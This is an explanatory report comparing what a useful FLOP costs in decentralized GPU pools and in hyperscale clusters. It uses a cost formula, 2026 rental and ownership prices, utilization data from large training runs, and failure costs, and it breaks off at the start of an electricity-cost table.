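# What a Useful FLOP Costs in Decentralized Training and in Hyperscale Clusters

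## What is a useful FLOP, and which arrangements are being compared?

Training turns a neural network with random settings into a working AI model. The arithmetic this takes is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, a large language model, on the order of 10^25 FLOPs. Developers train models on accelerators, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and the companies with the strongest models keep theirs in very large data centres. A smaller group of developers uses machines in many different places, connected over the internet, where an hour of GPU time may be cheaper to rent.

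GPU time is only an input to training a better model, and an hour on identical chips can contribute much more in one training run than in another. A run's useful FLOP are therefore the FLOP that a well-run single cluster would have needed to reach the same model quality. If a scattered network performs 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train a model that a good cluster could have produced with 2 × 10^23, it has delivered 2 × 10^23 useful FLOP and wasted a third of its work. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses nearly the same idea under the name "quality-adjusted compute", meaning the amount of centralized, well-allocated compute that would yield an equally good model.

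### How a model trains on many GPUs

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Its predictions depend on its parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusts in small steps. According to *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a handbook on GPU training from the AI company Hugging Face, each step has three parts. In the forward pass, the GPU runs text through the model to get predictions. In the backward pass, it computes the gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. The optimizer then uses the gradient to update the parameters. The text used in one step is called the batch, and recent large runs use batches of roughly 4 to 60 million tokens.

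No single GPU can do this for a large model. By the handbook's estimate, a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1,120 gigabytes of memory for its parameters, gradients and optimizer records, not counting intermediate results. An H100, Nvidia's widely used data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes. One chip would also take far too long. Developers therefore spread the work across many GPUs. The simplest method is data parallelism, in which several copies of the model each process their own share of the batch and compute their own gradient. The GPUs then synchronize by averaging all the gradients and applying the same update to every copy. Without this synchronization, the copies would become separate models, each trained on only a fraction of the data.

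A copy of the model that does not fit on one GPU must be split across several. Pipeline parallelism assigns different layers to different GPUs, and tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside a single layer. Both require the GPUs to exchange intermediate results within every step, so they depend even more on the network. A GPU sits idle while it waits for data it needs, and its owner or renter still pays for that time.

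### What distance changes

According to *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), GPUs exchange data at more than 500 gigabytes (4,000 gigabits) a second inside one server and more than 200 gigabits a second across a cluster. Between clusters in different regions, the rate can drop to hundreds of megabits a second, roughly a thousandth of the rate within a cluster.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long gradient exchange would take for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and learns from 14.8 trillion tokens in about 235,000 updates. Over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second, exchanging the full gradients would take about eight days per update, and the run would last some 5,000 years. Each exchange is about 43 trillion bits, which a single 200-gigabit link could carry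 in under four minutes (arithmetic on the published figures), and a cluster has many such links running in parallel.

Developers who train over the internet use low-communication training, in which each node (one participant's machine or group of machines) takes many steps alone and then exchanges compressed updates. This reduces the time spent waiting for communication, but the model usually learns less from each step.

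Strangers' machines also differ in speed, come and go, and in some cases may return wrong or faked results. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, that most training algorithms need synchronous updates, so a single failed or slow node can stall all the others. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, considers bandwidth the more important obstacle and expects careful engineering to handle unreliable machines and the lack of trust. That is a judgement about feasibility. A project that solves these problems can still have a higher cost per GPU-hour, because it has to pay for spare machines, repeated work and staff.

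### Four arrangements

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, use "distributed" for runs in which one entity coordinates several distant sites, and "decentralised" for runs on community-provided machines with no central coordinator. They add that no training protocol had yet become fully decentralised. Dong and colleagues similarly distinguish organizational from community-driven training. These categories are useful for questions of control, but cost also depends on who owns the machines, how powerful they are and what connects them, and these factors distinguish four arrangements.

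A hyperscale cluster has at least tens of thousands of accelerators at one site, connected by a dedicated fast network. Kryś and colleagues cite xAI's Grok 3 as an example of a model trained in one place. By Epoch AI's count, the largest sites in late 2025 held the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s.

Linked campuses are several large sites of one company that work on the same run over dedicated fibre. Companies use them largely because several smaller sites are easier to power than a single huge one. Kryś and colleagues put the largest runs of 2025 well above 100 megawatts, with projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, and few places can supply that much to a single customer. The United States also has a great deal of unused "dark" fibre, which a rich company can lease to connect its sites. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across more than one data centre, though the distances between them are not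 public.

Pooled data-centre nodes are servers of the same professional grade, but different parties own or rent them and they communicate over the ordinary internet. The startup Prime Intellect used this arrangement in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, with contributors on several continents. These pools are still small. The largest active one that Epoch AI found in late 2025, Covenant AI's Templar network, had about 1/300 of the effective throughput of a frontier data centre.

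A consumer pool consists of home computers with gaming GPUs on household internet connections. A gaming GPU has too little memory to hold a whole large model, so several homes may have to split one copy and pass intermediate results between them. Epoch AI reports that Pluralis Research has trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model through a volunteer network. Of the four arrangements, this one has the slowest links and the owners with the most varied reasons for taking part. Some ask for no payment, which makes the pool's costs unusually easy to misread.

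### The cost formula

A buyer who pays for one GPU-hour gets, at the very most, the chip's peak output for that hour. Several losses then come off, one after another, before anything useful remains. Dividing the money by what remains gives

cost per useful FLOP = p × (1 + o) ÷ (F × u × a × k × s)

with the following factors:

- p is the GPU-hour price, in dollars for one accelerator for one hour. It can stand for the market price or for the real cost of the hour, and the two may be far apart.
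- o is overhead: spending on validators (machines that check other machines' work), storage, data transfer and coordination, as a fraction of spending on GPU-hours.
- F is the peak, the most FLOP the chip can do in an hour according to its maker. It holds only for a stated number format, since many recent chips do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones.
- u is model FLOP utilization (MFU), the share of the peak that goes into the model's own arithmetic while a node is computing.
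- a is the computing-time share, the part of wall-clock time that a node spends computing rather than synchronizing, waiting or recovering from a failure.
- k is the kept share, the part of the nodes' completed work that enters the model.
- s is learning efficiency: the compute a single cluster needs for a given quality, divided by what the distributed method needs for the same quality.

For a well-run single cluster, s equals 1 by definition. Two older projects illustrate how far o and k can move. Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues (2021), in *Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations*, warned that renting cloud GPUs in different regions could add more than $3,000 a month in network charges to a hardware bill of $2,074, which puts o above 1.4. They could avoid the charge by choosing providers that do not bill for traffic, so distance does not make it inevitable. Anderson (2019), in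 *BOINC*, describes the software behind volunteer science projects such as SETI@home, which can guard against false results by giving each job to two unrelated computers and comparing the answers. That at least halves the effective capacity, so k is at most 0.5. A refinement that mostly trusts computers with a good record brings k back close to 1.

Improving one factor can also worsen another. When a node synchronizes less often, it spends more of its time computing, which raises a, but its copy of the model drifts further from the others, which tends to lower s. Idle time alone is therefore a poor measure of cost.

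Many developers publish utilization figures that divide throughput over the whole training step, including waiting, by the peak. Such a figure already equals u × a, so multiplying it by a again would count the waiting twice. Hugging Face's handbook distinguishes MFU from hardware FLOP utilization, which also counts arithmetic that GPUs repeat to save memory. Repeating the arithmetic doesn't improve the model, so u should exclude it.

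An example with invented numbers shows how a chip that is cheaper to rent can still cost more per useful FLOP. The decentralized pool and the hyperscale cluster use the same chip, but the pool rents it at half the price.

| | Single cluster | Scattered pool |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hour price, p | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| Overhead, o | 0 | 0.20 |
| Peak FLOP per hour, F | 4 × 10^18 | 4 × 10^18 |
| Utilization, u | 0.50 | 0.50 |
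| Computing-time share, a | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Kept share, k | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Learning efficiency, s | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Useful FLOP per GPU-hour | 2 × 10^18 | 0.96 × 10^18 |
| Cost of 10^18 useful FLOP | $1.00 | $1.25 |

Each of the pool's losses is modest, but multiplied together they cut the useful output of each GPU-hour by more than half, and overhead adds to the cost. A run of 10^24 useful FLOP would cost $1 million in the cluster and $1.25 million in the pool. The pool would break even at 80 cents per GPU-hour, a discount of 60 per cent. It would also need about 1.04 million GPU-hours, compared with the cluster's 500,000. With the same number of chips, the run would take about twice as long, and the formula does not include the cost of that delay.

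The result depends on the measured values, and different values can reverse it. If the pool lost none of its work, had 5 per cent overhead and reached 0.95 for both a and s, the same dollar-an-hour chips would deliver 10^18 useful FLOP for about 58 cents.

### Whose cost?

The p in the formula is also ambiguous, because people use "cost" for at least three different sums. The first is the value of the resources used: electricity, wear on the hardware, network capacity, people's time, and the other work the machine could have done. The second is the price a buyer pays for the GPU-hour, which includes the owner's profit but can fall below the value of the resources when someone else subsidizes the hour. The third is the amount paid by the sponsor who organizes the run, which excludes any costs that others bear.

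Volunteer computing is the clearest case of a project paying only part of what its computation costs. Anderson explains that volunteers buy and maintain their devices and pay for the electricity and internet connection, while the scientists pay for a few servers and some staff. He estimates that a typical project costs the scientists around $100,000 a year, and several projects of that size each averaged about one petaFLOP per second (10^15 FLOP each second). At the cloud price he used, renting the same throughput would have cost $42 million a year, 420 times as much.

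The ratio is correct for a scientist with a small grant. But it compares what a cloud customer pays with what a sponsor spends and leaves out what the volunteers spend, so it does not show that home computers do the work with a 420th of the resources. The volunteers' electricity belongs in the first sum and is absent from the third. Anderson leaves open which side uses less energy overall. Data-centre machines do more computation per watt, but they need air conditioning, and in a cold climate the heat from a home computer replaces some heating. He adds that the answer makes no difference to the scientist, who does not pay for the power.

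His figures also are for jobs that a computer can finish on its own. He describes volunteer computing as less suitable for work with a very high ratio of communication to computing, and conventional training has such a ratio.

A company GPU that would otherwise sit idle overnight is cheap to use, since the company gives up little by lending it. In *DICOMPUTE*, a study of running finished models on scattered machines, Kakkad, Khekade and colleagues (2026) still insist on counting depreciation, maintenance, downtime and a realistic opportunity cost for the owner. They work for a blockchain company and have no obvious motive to inflate the cost of distribution. In the consumer pool and in networks that pay contributors with newly issued cryptocurrency, resources, price and outlay can differ enough to determine which side looks cheaper.

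### The missing comparison

Hardly anyone has measured this full cost for a large model. In their survey, Allen and colleagues, most of them university researchers who work on blockchains, find that decentralized projects have focused on showing that such training is feasible and do not typically report total costs for computation and communication. The developers of Covenant-72B, the largest model in this category that the survey team knew of, reported better communication efficiency than earlier internet-based runs but did not say how their approach compares with training in a single data centre. Allen and colleagues call for standardized cost models and for comparisons of complete training runs in dollars.

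They also object to the metric that GPU networks do advertise, dollars per GPU-hour, which they write "can be a misleading metric". They prefer training iterations per unit of cost. This is better because a slow link or an idle chip lowers the number of iterations a dollar buys, but it is still inadequate when the two sides train by different methods. An iteration in which nodes have drifted apart may improve the model less than an iteration in a cluster, and only a comparison at equal model quality, the factor s, accounts for this difference.

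Some direct comparisons exist for smaller jobs, and several favour distribution. In a survey, Dong and colleagues cite an experiment across four continents in which spot instances, cloud machines that are cheap because the provider may take them back at short notice, were more cost-efficient than two centralized set-ups. The experiment used eight virtual machines, and its largest language model had about 560 million parameters. Another system trained on low-priority machines at about a fifth of the price of dedicated servers without losing throughput. Dong and colleagues also warn that the prices of such machines swing widely, and that repeated computation and waiting can lengthen a run and raise its total cost.

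At larger scale, the closest thing to a dollar comparison is a simulation by Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He estimates that training over links of 100 megabits a second costs about three times as much as centralized training, counting only hardware. For other costs, and for runs that developers have carried out, the factors have to come from separate experiments with different models, chips and baselines. A total that combines these factors is calculated from published figures, with assumptions for any factor a developer didn't report.

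## What does a useful FLOP cost in a hyperscale cluster?

Decentralized training has to beat the price of a large single cluster. For a well-run cluster, learning efficiency is 1, and the kept share is also 1 if work destroyed in a crash counts as lost computing time. The cost then depends on the GPU-hour price, the chip's peak throughput, utilization, the time lost to failures and a little overhead. Public figures exist for most of these, but rarely for the same run.

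### What the owner of a cluster pays for

The usual way to estimate the cost of a training run is to spread the hardware's purchase price over the hours it will work before replacement, then add electricity. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) describes this method, but its estimates leave out electricity, switches and network cables. Epoch AI's follow-up, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), includes them. For models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, it puts hardware at 47–67 per cent of development cost, research staff at 29–49 per cent and energy at 2–6 per cent. Server parts other than the AI chips account for 15–22 per cent of the total, and the network between servers for 9–13 per cent.

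The network therefore accounts for about 19 per cent of the hardware budget, calculated from those ranges. This comparison should exclude research staff costs, because someone has to design the model wherever it is trained.

Those shares come from older clusters and have no separate line for the building, but a rough estimate of an owner's current cost per GPU-hour is still possible. IntuitionLabs's October 2026 price guide lists the H200, which does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but has more memory, at about $31,000. A server with eight of them is about $315,000, or $39,400 per GPU. If the network is again 19 per cent of hardware cost, the total comes to about $48,600 per GPU.

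The table below spreads that sum over four or six years, with the GPU in use 90 per cent of the time. The other inputs are assumptions: interest of 8 per cent on half the purchase price, 1.4 kilowatts per GPU including cooling, electricity at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, and 20 cents an hour for the building, cooling plant and operating staff.

| Owner's cost per GPU-hour (calculated) | Hardware lasts 4 years | Hardware lasts 6 years |
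|---|---|---|
| GPU | $0.98 | $0.66 |
| Other server parts | $0.27 | $0.18 |
| Cluster network | $0.29 | $0.20 |
| Interest | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Electricity | $0.11 | $0.11 |
| Building, cooling plant, operating staff | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Total | $2.10 | $1.60 |

How long the hardware lasts matters far more than the electricity bill. Even free power would lower the total by only 5–7 per cent.

Including its share of the interest, the cluster network accounts for about 15 or 16 per cent of the total cost. An owner who bought the same servers and connected them over the internet would save at most that much, less the price of the internet connection. A distributed run on such servers would break even only if waiting, discarded work and poorer learning together reduced its useful output by no more than about 15 per cent. Both setups keep the fast links inside each server. Someone who rents servers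 saves money only if machines without a cluster network rent for less.

### What a GPU-hour costs to rent in autumn 2026

H100 prices vary widely even within the same week. On 16 October 2026, an index of completed rentals from neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) stood at $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised on-demand price, for renting without a long commitment, was $3.53. The index gives more weight to larger-volume rentals, and the advertised figure comes from only 36 listings.

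Advertised prices are a poor guide to what large buyers pay. Most of the market runs on privately negotiated contracts of six months or longer, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). SemiAnalysis helps AI companies find GPUs to rent, so it sees deals that never appear on a price list but also has business in the market it describes. The large general-purpose clouds list much higher rates. Amazon charges $5.97 per H100-hour for capacity booked and paid for in advance, according to a later update to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). Google's on-demand list price works out at about $11.06 in IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026).

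The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, has more than twice the H100's peak 16-bit throughput and costs about twice as much to rent.

| Dollars per GPU-hour | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised on-demand median, November 2026 | $3.92 | $7.99 |
| Neocloud rental index, 10 October 2026 | $2.82 | $5.93 |
| Contract | $2.10–2.70 (one year, April 2026) | $4.70–6.00 (estimate, October 2026) |
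| Owner's cost (calculated) | $1.60–2.10 | $2.10–2.75, possibly much more |

The on-demand medians come from Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which also includes a median of $3.26 for reserved H100s. The reserved figure mixes commitments of different lengths and excludes negotiated contracts. The neocloud rates come from Silicon Data, as reported by IntuitionLabs, and the H100 contract range comes from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

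The B200 contract figure is an estimate from two sources. SemiAnalysis found contract prices of $2.40–3.10 in August 2025. In June 2026 the head of Baseten, which runs AI models for customers, said his cloud providers would charge about 94 per cent more for B200s when contracts were renewed in October (Wallstreetcn, *NVIDIA B200 Lease Rates Set to Double*, 2026). The estimate applies that increase to the SemiAnalysis range, although Baseten may have been paying a different price before the increase.

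The owner's figure for the B200 is even less reliable. It is scaled up from the H100 calculation using a chip price of $40,000, the middle of IntuitionLabs' range. Quotes for servers with a closely related chip, the B300, differ by a factor of two or more. IntuitionLabs gives $300,000–350,000 for eight GPUs, while Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, gives $770,000–1.2 million in the United States. At $770,000, an owner would pay about $3.55 per GPU per hour even if the purchase were spread over six years.

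These prices have risen sharply within a year. SemiAnalysis' range for a one-year H100 contract was $1.45–1.95 in October 2025, and many in the industry expected it to fall further as Blackwell chips arrived. But demand for running AI models rose, and on-demand H100s sold out by February 2026. By October, H100 rental prices were 35 per cent higher than in January and B200 prices were 120 per cent higher, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, which cites the price tracker Ornn. Advertised H100 prices rose less. IntuitionLabs gives a median of $3.50, about 13 per cent above a year earlier.

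A dollar figure from a 2025 paper can therefore be badly out of date by autumn 2026, even if the paper's technical results still hold. A fair comparison uses prices from the same date for both arrangements.

### How much of the peak a large run achieves

Nvidia specifies a peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the H100, or 3.56 × 10^18 an hour. Its headline figure is twice as high because it assumes a pattern of zeros in the data that is normally absent in training. No large training run comes close to the 989 trillion peak, since GPUs spend part of their time moving data and waiting for each other.

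*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives unusually detailed utilization figures for Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on up to 16,384 H100s. Utilization was 43 per cent on 8,192 GPUs and 41 per cent on 16,384, and it fell to 38 per cent when Meta trained the model on very long texts. These percentages already account for time spent waiting for the network within each training step, so we only need to subtract the time lost between steps.

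Totals for the whole run provide a check. Training took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and Meta reports 30.84 million GPU-hours for the model. Dividing these published figures gives about 1.23 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour, or 35 per cent of the 16-bit peak. The GPU-hour total may include some work outside the main run. Epoch AI assumed the same 35 per cent for older systems in its 2023 study.

DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a mixture-of-experts model. It sends each token through only a few of its many specialized parts, so only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are used for each token. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format. It used H800s, versions of the H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia made for export to China.

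DeepSeek's technical report (2024) gives 2.664 million GPU-hours for the main training stage. At the standard estimate of six FLOP per active parameter per token, that stage took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 1.23 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour. This is 35 per cent of the chip's 16-bit peak and about 17 per cent of its 8-bit peak.

The match between the two runs is partly a coincidence. DeepSeek's chips benefited from 8-bit arithmetic but had slower links, and mixture-of-experts models need a lot of communication. Each FLOP may also improve such a model more than it would a model like Llama 3, so a distributed run should be compared with a single-cluster run of the same type of model. Still, about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP per H100-hour is a reasonable figure for what large runs have achieved.

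### What failures cost

Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days, about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused roughly 78 per cent of them. Meta still spent more than 90 per cent of the time on effective training, mostly thanks to automatic recovery.

If all 16,384 GPUs ran throughout, Meta's interruption rate works out to one for every 51,000 GPU-hours. At the same rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every half-hour. Hardware failures are therefore a problem for a single cluster as well as for scattered nodes, because one broken GPU can halt all the others.

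Nanos, Shan and Cheang (2026), in *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?*, work out what such stops cost. Developers regularly save the state of the model as a checkpoint and restart from it after a failure. If a spare server is ready, each failure loses

(time to notice + half the checkpoint interval + restart time) × GPUs in the job + repair time × GPUs in the failed unit

in GPU-hours. Half the interval appears because a failure strikes, on average, midway between two checkpoints, and the GPUs have to repeat everything since the last one.

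Their example is a job on 4,096 GPUs in a cluster of 5,184 Blackwell GB300s, at an assumed $4 per GPU-hour. A weaker provider takes an hour to notice a failure, and the job then takes 15 minutes to restart. The delay alone wastes 5,120 GPU-hours, or about $20,000, per failure (arithmetic). A good provider notices within 15 minutes, and the customer's software moves the work to a spare machine without a full restart.

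Over the whole contract, failures and the measures against them cost about 6 per cent at the good provider, 11 per cent at a large general-purpose cloud and 21 per cent at the weaker one. These figures come from a model by Nanos and colleagues that uses assumed failure rates, and the 6 per cent also depends on good recovery software. In two other scenarios, they assume a failure every 25,000 GPU-hours at a good provider, about twice the rate of Meta's interruptions.

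Protecting a job against failures also takes time, memory and spare servers. TorchFT is free software that lets the rest of a job continue when one group of GPUs fails. In Nanos and colleagues' first tests, it made comparable jobs more than 10 per cent slower. Amazon's system keeps extra copies of the model's state in GPU memory and recovers in under two minutes instead of about 15, but the copies take up memory that training could use. Nanos and colleagues assume a 5 per cent loss from this. Experienced providers also hold 2–6 per cent of their servers in reserve.

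### The reference figure

This calculation of the cost per useful FLOP uses the H100 because its prices and performance are the best documented, and SemiAnalysis notes that it can still offer the best value for training. The reference case uses October's rental price for completed deals, with u at 0.39 and a at 0.90, both in line with Meta's results. It also includes an assumed 5 per cent overhead for storage and management.

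One GPU-hour then yields 3.56 × 10^18 × 0.39 × 0.90 = 1.25 × 10^18 useful FLOP, close to the average per GPU-hour that Meta and DeepSeek achieved over their whole runs. That GPU-hour costs $2.74 × 1.05 = $2.88, or about $2.30 per 10^18 useful FLOP.

| | Low: efficient owner | Reference: renter | High: renter with a weak provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hour price, p | $1.60 (owner's cost) | $2.74 (market price) | $3.26 (market price) |
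| Overhead, o | 0 (already in p) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Peak per hour, F (16-bit) | 3.56 × 10^18 | 3.56 × 10^18 | 3.56 × 10^18 |
| Utilization, u | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Computing-time share, a | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Useful FLOP per GPU-hour | 1.44 × 10^18 | 1.25 × 10^18 | 1.07 × 10^18 |
| Cost of 10^18 useful FLOP | $1.11 | $2.30 | $3.20 |

The low case combines six-year hardware with Meta's best utilization and the good provider's losses. The high case uses Sarı's reserved price and the weak provider's losses. Training a model the size of the largest Llama 3 would cost about $87 million at the reference figure, $42 million in the low case and $122 million in the high case. DeepSeek assumed a price of $2 per GPU-hour for its own GPUs, which works out to $1.62 per 10^18 FLOP.

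At the 10 October index prices, 10^18 useful FLOP cost $2.19 on a B200 and $2.37 on an H100. The B200 figure is based on its 16-bit peak of 8.1 × 10^18 FLOP an hour and assumes the same utilization and computing-time share as the H100. By 28 November, however, a B200-hour had reached $9.52 and an H100-hour $2.95, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At those prices, 10^18 useful FLOP would cost about $3.50 on the B200, some 40 per cent more than on the H100. The November figures may come from a different index, so part of the increase may reflect a change of method. Better use of 8-bit arithmetic would lower the B200's cost per useful FLOP.

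### Why the largest companies pay less

Epoch AI treats cloud prices as an upper bound on the real cost of training because they normally include the provider's profit. Prices can fall below that cost in a glut, when providers accept anything above their running costs rather than leave GPUs idle. In autumn 2026 the market was tight, and the calculated cost of owning an H100 was 23–42 per cent below the October rental price. A company that designs its own chips may pay even less per hour, but only after paying for several generations of development, as Epoch AI points out in Google's case.

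Companies that don't own enough hardware can get part of this advantage through very large contracts. SemiAnalysis describes four- and five-year deals for 50 or 100 megawatts, enough for roughly 24,000 to 48,000 GB300s. The AI company gets a say in the cluster's design and often manages more of the software itself. The provider can use the contract to borrow on good terms, particularly if a large cloud company with a top credit rating guarantees the deal.

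A small developer can't offer any of this. It may need 64 GPUs for a few months, and it has neither the credit rating nor the cash to pay a fifth or more of a long contract in advance. In early 2026 it was often hard to find GPUs at all. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had completely sold out. Some customers were bidding $14 an hour for B200s that Amazon could take back at short notice.

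Cheap internal GPU-hours still have an opportunity cost. An owner who trains on H100s for $1.60 an hour gives up the chance to rent them out for $2.74, less the expense of finding and serving customers. The low case is therefore what a hyperscaler spends, and the reference case is closer to the market value of the GPU time. A pool that rents its machines has to beat $2.30 per 10^18 useful FLOP to attract an ordinary developer, but it would have to get near $1.11 to save money for a company that already owns a cluster with spare capacity.

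## Are GPU-hours cheaper outside the large clusters?

In October, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour and could deliver at most 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP in that time. That is 77 cents per 10^18 peak FLOP before any losses, which is the p ÷ F part of the formula. A scattered pool usually loses more of its peak than a cluster does, so its price per peak FLOP has to be clearly lower to match the cluster's cost per useful FLOP.

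Cheap GPU-hours come mainly from online marketplaces, cloud machines that the provider can reclaim at short notice, and gaming cards. Data-centre chips often cost less on marketplaces. Gaming cards are cheap by the hour, but they do so much less computation in that hour that renting one at the typical price saves nothing. They are a bargain when their owner would otherwise leave them idle.

### What marketplaces charge

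Independent hosts set their own prices on the marketplace Vast.ai, and many of their machines are in professional data centres. Akash, Theta and io.net also rent out other people's machines, but they are built around cryptocurrency payments.

In June 2026 the median price of an H100 on Vast was $1.93 an hour, according to the price tracker gpu-cost.pages.dev (2026). That is 54 cents per 10^18 peak FLOP. RunPod, a competing service, charged $3.29 for the same chip. But RunPod charged less than Vast for the H200 and for a slower version of the H100.

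The saving depends heavily on which price Vast's is compared with. Vast's own guide, *How Much Does It Cost to Rent a GPU in the Cloud?* (2026), gives a July price of $6.16 for an H100 from CoreWeave, a large neocloud. Vast's $1.93 is 69 per cent below that, 41 per cent below RunPod's price, and only 18 per cent below the $2.35 that SemiAnalysis found for one-year contracts in March. Leaving out the cluster network saves an owner about 15 per cent, and marketplace servers usually lack one, so this could account for most of the discount from the contract price.

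Sellers choose the more flattering comparisons. Allen and colleagues quote two advertisements from late 2025. Akash reported average savings of 70–85 per cent relative to Amazon's cloud, and Theta promised 50–70 per cent on chips such as the H100 without naming a competitor in the quoted line. Even a true claim may mean little. A 70 per cent discount from Google's on-demand list price of $11.06 would leave $3.32, which is more than renters were paying neoclouds in October. The same discount from the $5.97 that Amazon charges for H100s booked in advance would be a real saving, since it would leave $1.79.

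Sarı gives a median price of $1.79 an hour for H100s on the marketplace Lium in November, when the median across all providers was $3.92. Lium is part of Bittensor, a network that pays suppliers partly in newly issued tokens, so renters may not be paying the full cost of the machines.

Some of the lowest prices also reflect doubts about the host. On Vast, an RTX 4090 from a verified host costs about twice as much as one from an unverified host, according to CCIR, a research project on GPU prices. Verified H100s, however, can be cheaper than unverified ones. A developer who fills a pool with the cheapest gaming cards is likely to get the hosts that other renters trust least.

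### Hours that the provider can take back

Vast's *GPU Pricing* page advertises interruptible hours as at least 50 per cent cheaper than uninterrupted ones. After each interruption, the renter has to restart from the last checkpoint.

Sarı compares both kinds of price from the same provider for the same chip in the same month. The typical discount in November was about 46 per cent, both for the newest chips and for the group that includes the H100. Applying that discount to the median on-demand prices gives roughly $2.11 an hour for an H100 and $4.34 for a B200. These are estimates, because the discount is a median across several chip models. They are also based on high advertised prices, so the H100 estimate is only 23 per cent below the $2.74 that renters were paying neoclouds for uninterrupted hours.

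Short-term prices can also rise quickly. The investor Tunguz reports that the B200's price on one index of this market rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later. A developer who began a two-month run in March would have been paying twice as much per hour before it ended. Interruptible hours are cheapest when providers have spare machines, and in autumn 2026 they had few. These hours are more useful to a developer who can pause a run and wait for a lower price than to one with a deadline.

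### Renting a gaming card

The RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 are Nvidia's top gaming cards of the last two generations. Sarı's median rental prices for November are 48 cents an hour for the 4090 and 72 cents for the 5090, a fraction of the price of an H100. A fair comparison has to use each card's peak FLOP rate for training.

Training multiplies long lists of numbers and adds up the products. The numbers can be in a 16-bit format, but a 16-bit running total would round away many small contributions. Developers therefore normally keep the total in 32 bits, and Nvidia describes 16-bit arithmetic with 32-bit totals as the training mode of its chips. On gaming cards, this mode runs half as fast as 16-bit arithmetic with 16-bit totals. Nvidia's specifications list the RTX 4090 at 330 trillion operations a second with 16-bit totals and 165 trillion with 32-bit totals, and the RTX 5090 at 419 trillion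 and 209.5 trillion. The H100's figure of 989 trillion is already for 32-bit totals.

A rented RTX 4090 costs slightly more than a rented H100 for the same arithmetic, but mismatched published figures can make it look about a quarter of the price. *Nvidia Reveals Ada Lovelace GPU Secrets*, from Tom's Hardware, lists 661 trillion operations per second for the RTX 4090, four times its training peak. This assumes that the chip adds up results in 16 bits and that the data has the pattern of zeros that doubles Nvidia's headline numbers. The error comes from comparing that figure with the H100's 989 trillion. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic doubles the peak of both chips, so the comparison doesn't change.

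| Source and date (2026) | Chip | Price per hour | Per 10^18 peak FLOP (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neocloud rentals, October (reference) | H100 | $2.74 | $0.77 |
| Advertised on-demand median, November | H100 | $3.92 | $1.10 |
| Vast median, June | H100 | $1.93 | $0.54 |
| Vast median, June | B200 | $4.23 | $0.52 |
| Lium median, November | H100 | $1.79 | $0.50 |
| Interruptible, November (estimate) | H100 | $2.11 | $0.59 |
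| Interruptible, November (estimate) | B200 | $4.34 | $0.54 |
| Advertised on-demand median, November | RTX 4090 | $0.48 | $0.81 |
| Advertised on-demand median, November | RTX 5090 | $0.72 | $0.95 |
| Vast interruptible median, June | RTX 4090 | $0.20 | $0.34 |

The last row, from gpu-cost.pages.dev's *Vast.ai GPU rental pricing* (2026), shows that some owners accept far less than the typical price. CostBench's *All Vast.ai Plans & Pricing* also lists uninterrupted hours from 33 cents on an RTX 4090 and 40 cents on an RTX 5090, or about 55 and 53 cents per 10^18 peak FLOP. These are the cheapest offers on the site, and a large pool would soon use them up.

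Renters pay a relatively high price per peak FLOP for gaming cards because they rarely want them for training large models. Vast recommends the RTX 4090 and 5090 for adapting smaller models, and both are popular for running finished models. For a job that fits on one card, 48 cents an hour is a good price even if the card is no cheaper per FLOP than an H100.

### Electricity at home and in a data centre

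Electricity accounts for 5–7 per cent of the cost of owning an H100 in a cluster. The share is much larger for a gaming card at home, because the card uses more energy per FLOP and households pay more per kilowatt-hour.

Nvidia rates the RTX 4090 at 450 watts and the RTX 5090 at 575 watts. The table adds an assumed 200 watts to each for the rest of the computer and for cooling. For the H100 it uses 1,400 watts including cooling, as in the calculation of the owner's cost. It assumes round electricity prices of 18 cents a kilowatt-hour for an American household, 45 cents for a German one and 8 cents for a data centre.

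| | Kilowatt-hours per 10^18 peak FLOP | Electricity cost per 10^18 peak FLOP |
|---|---|---|
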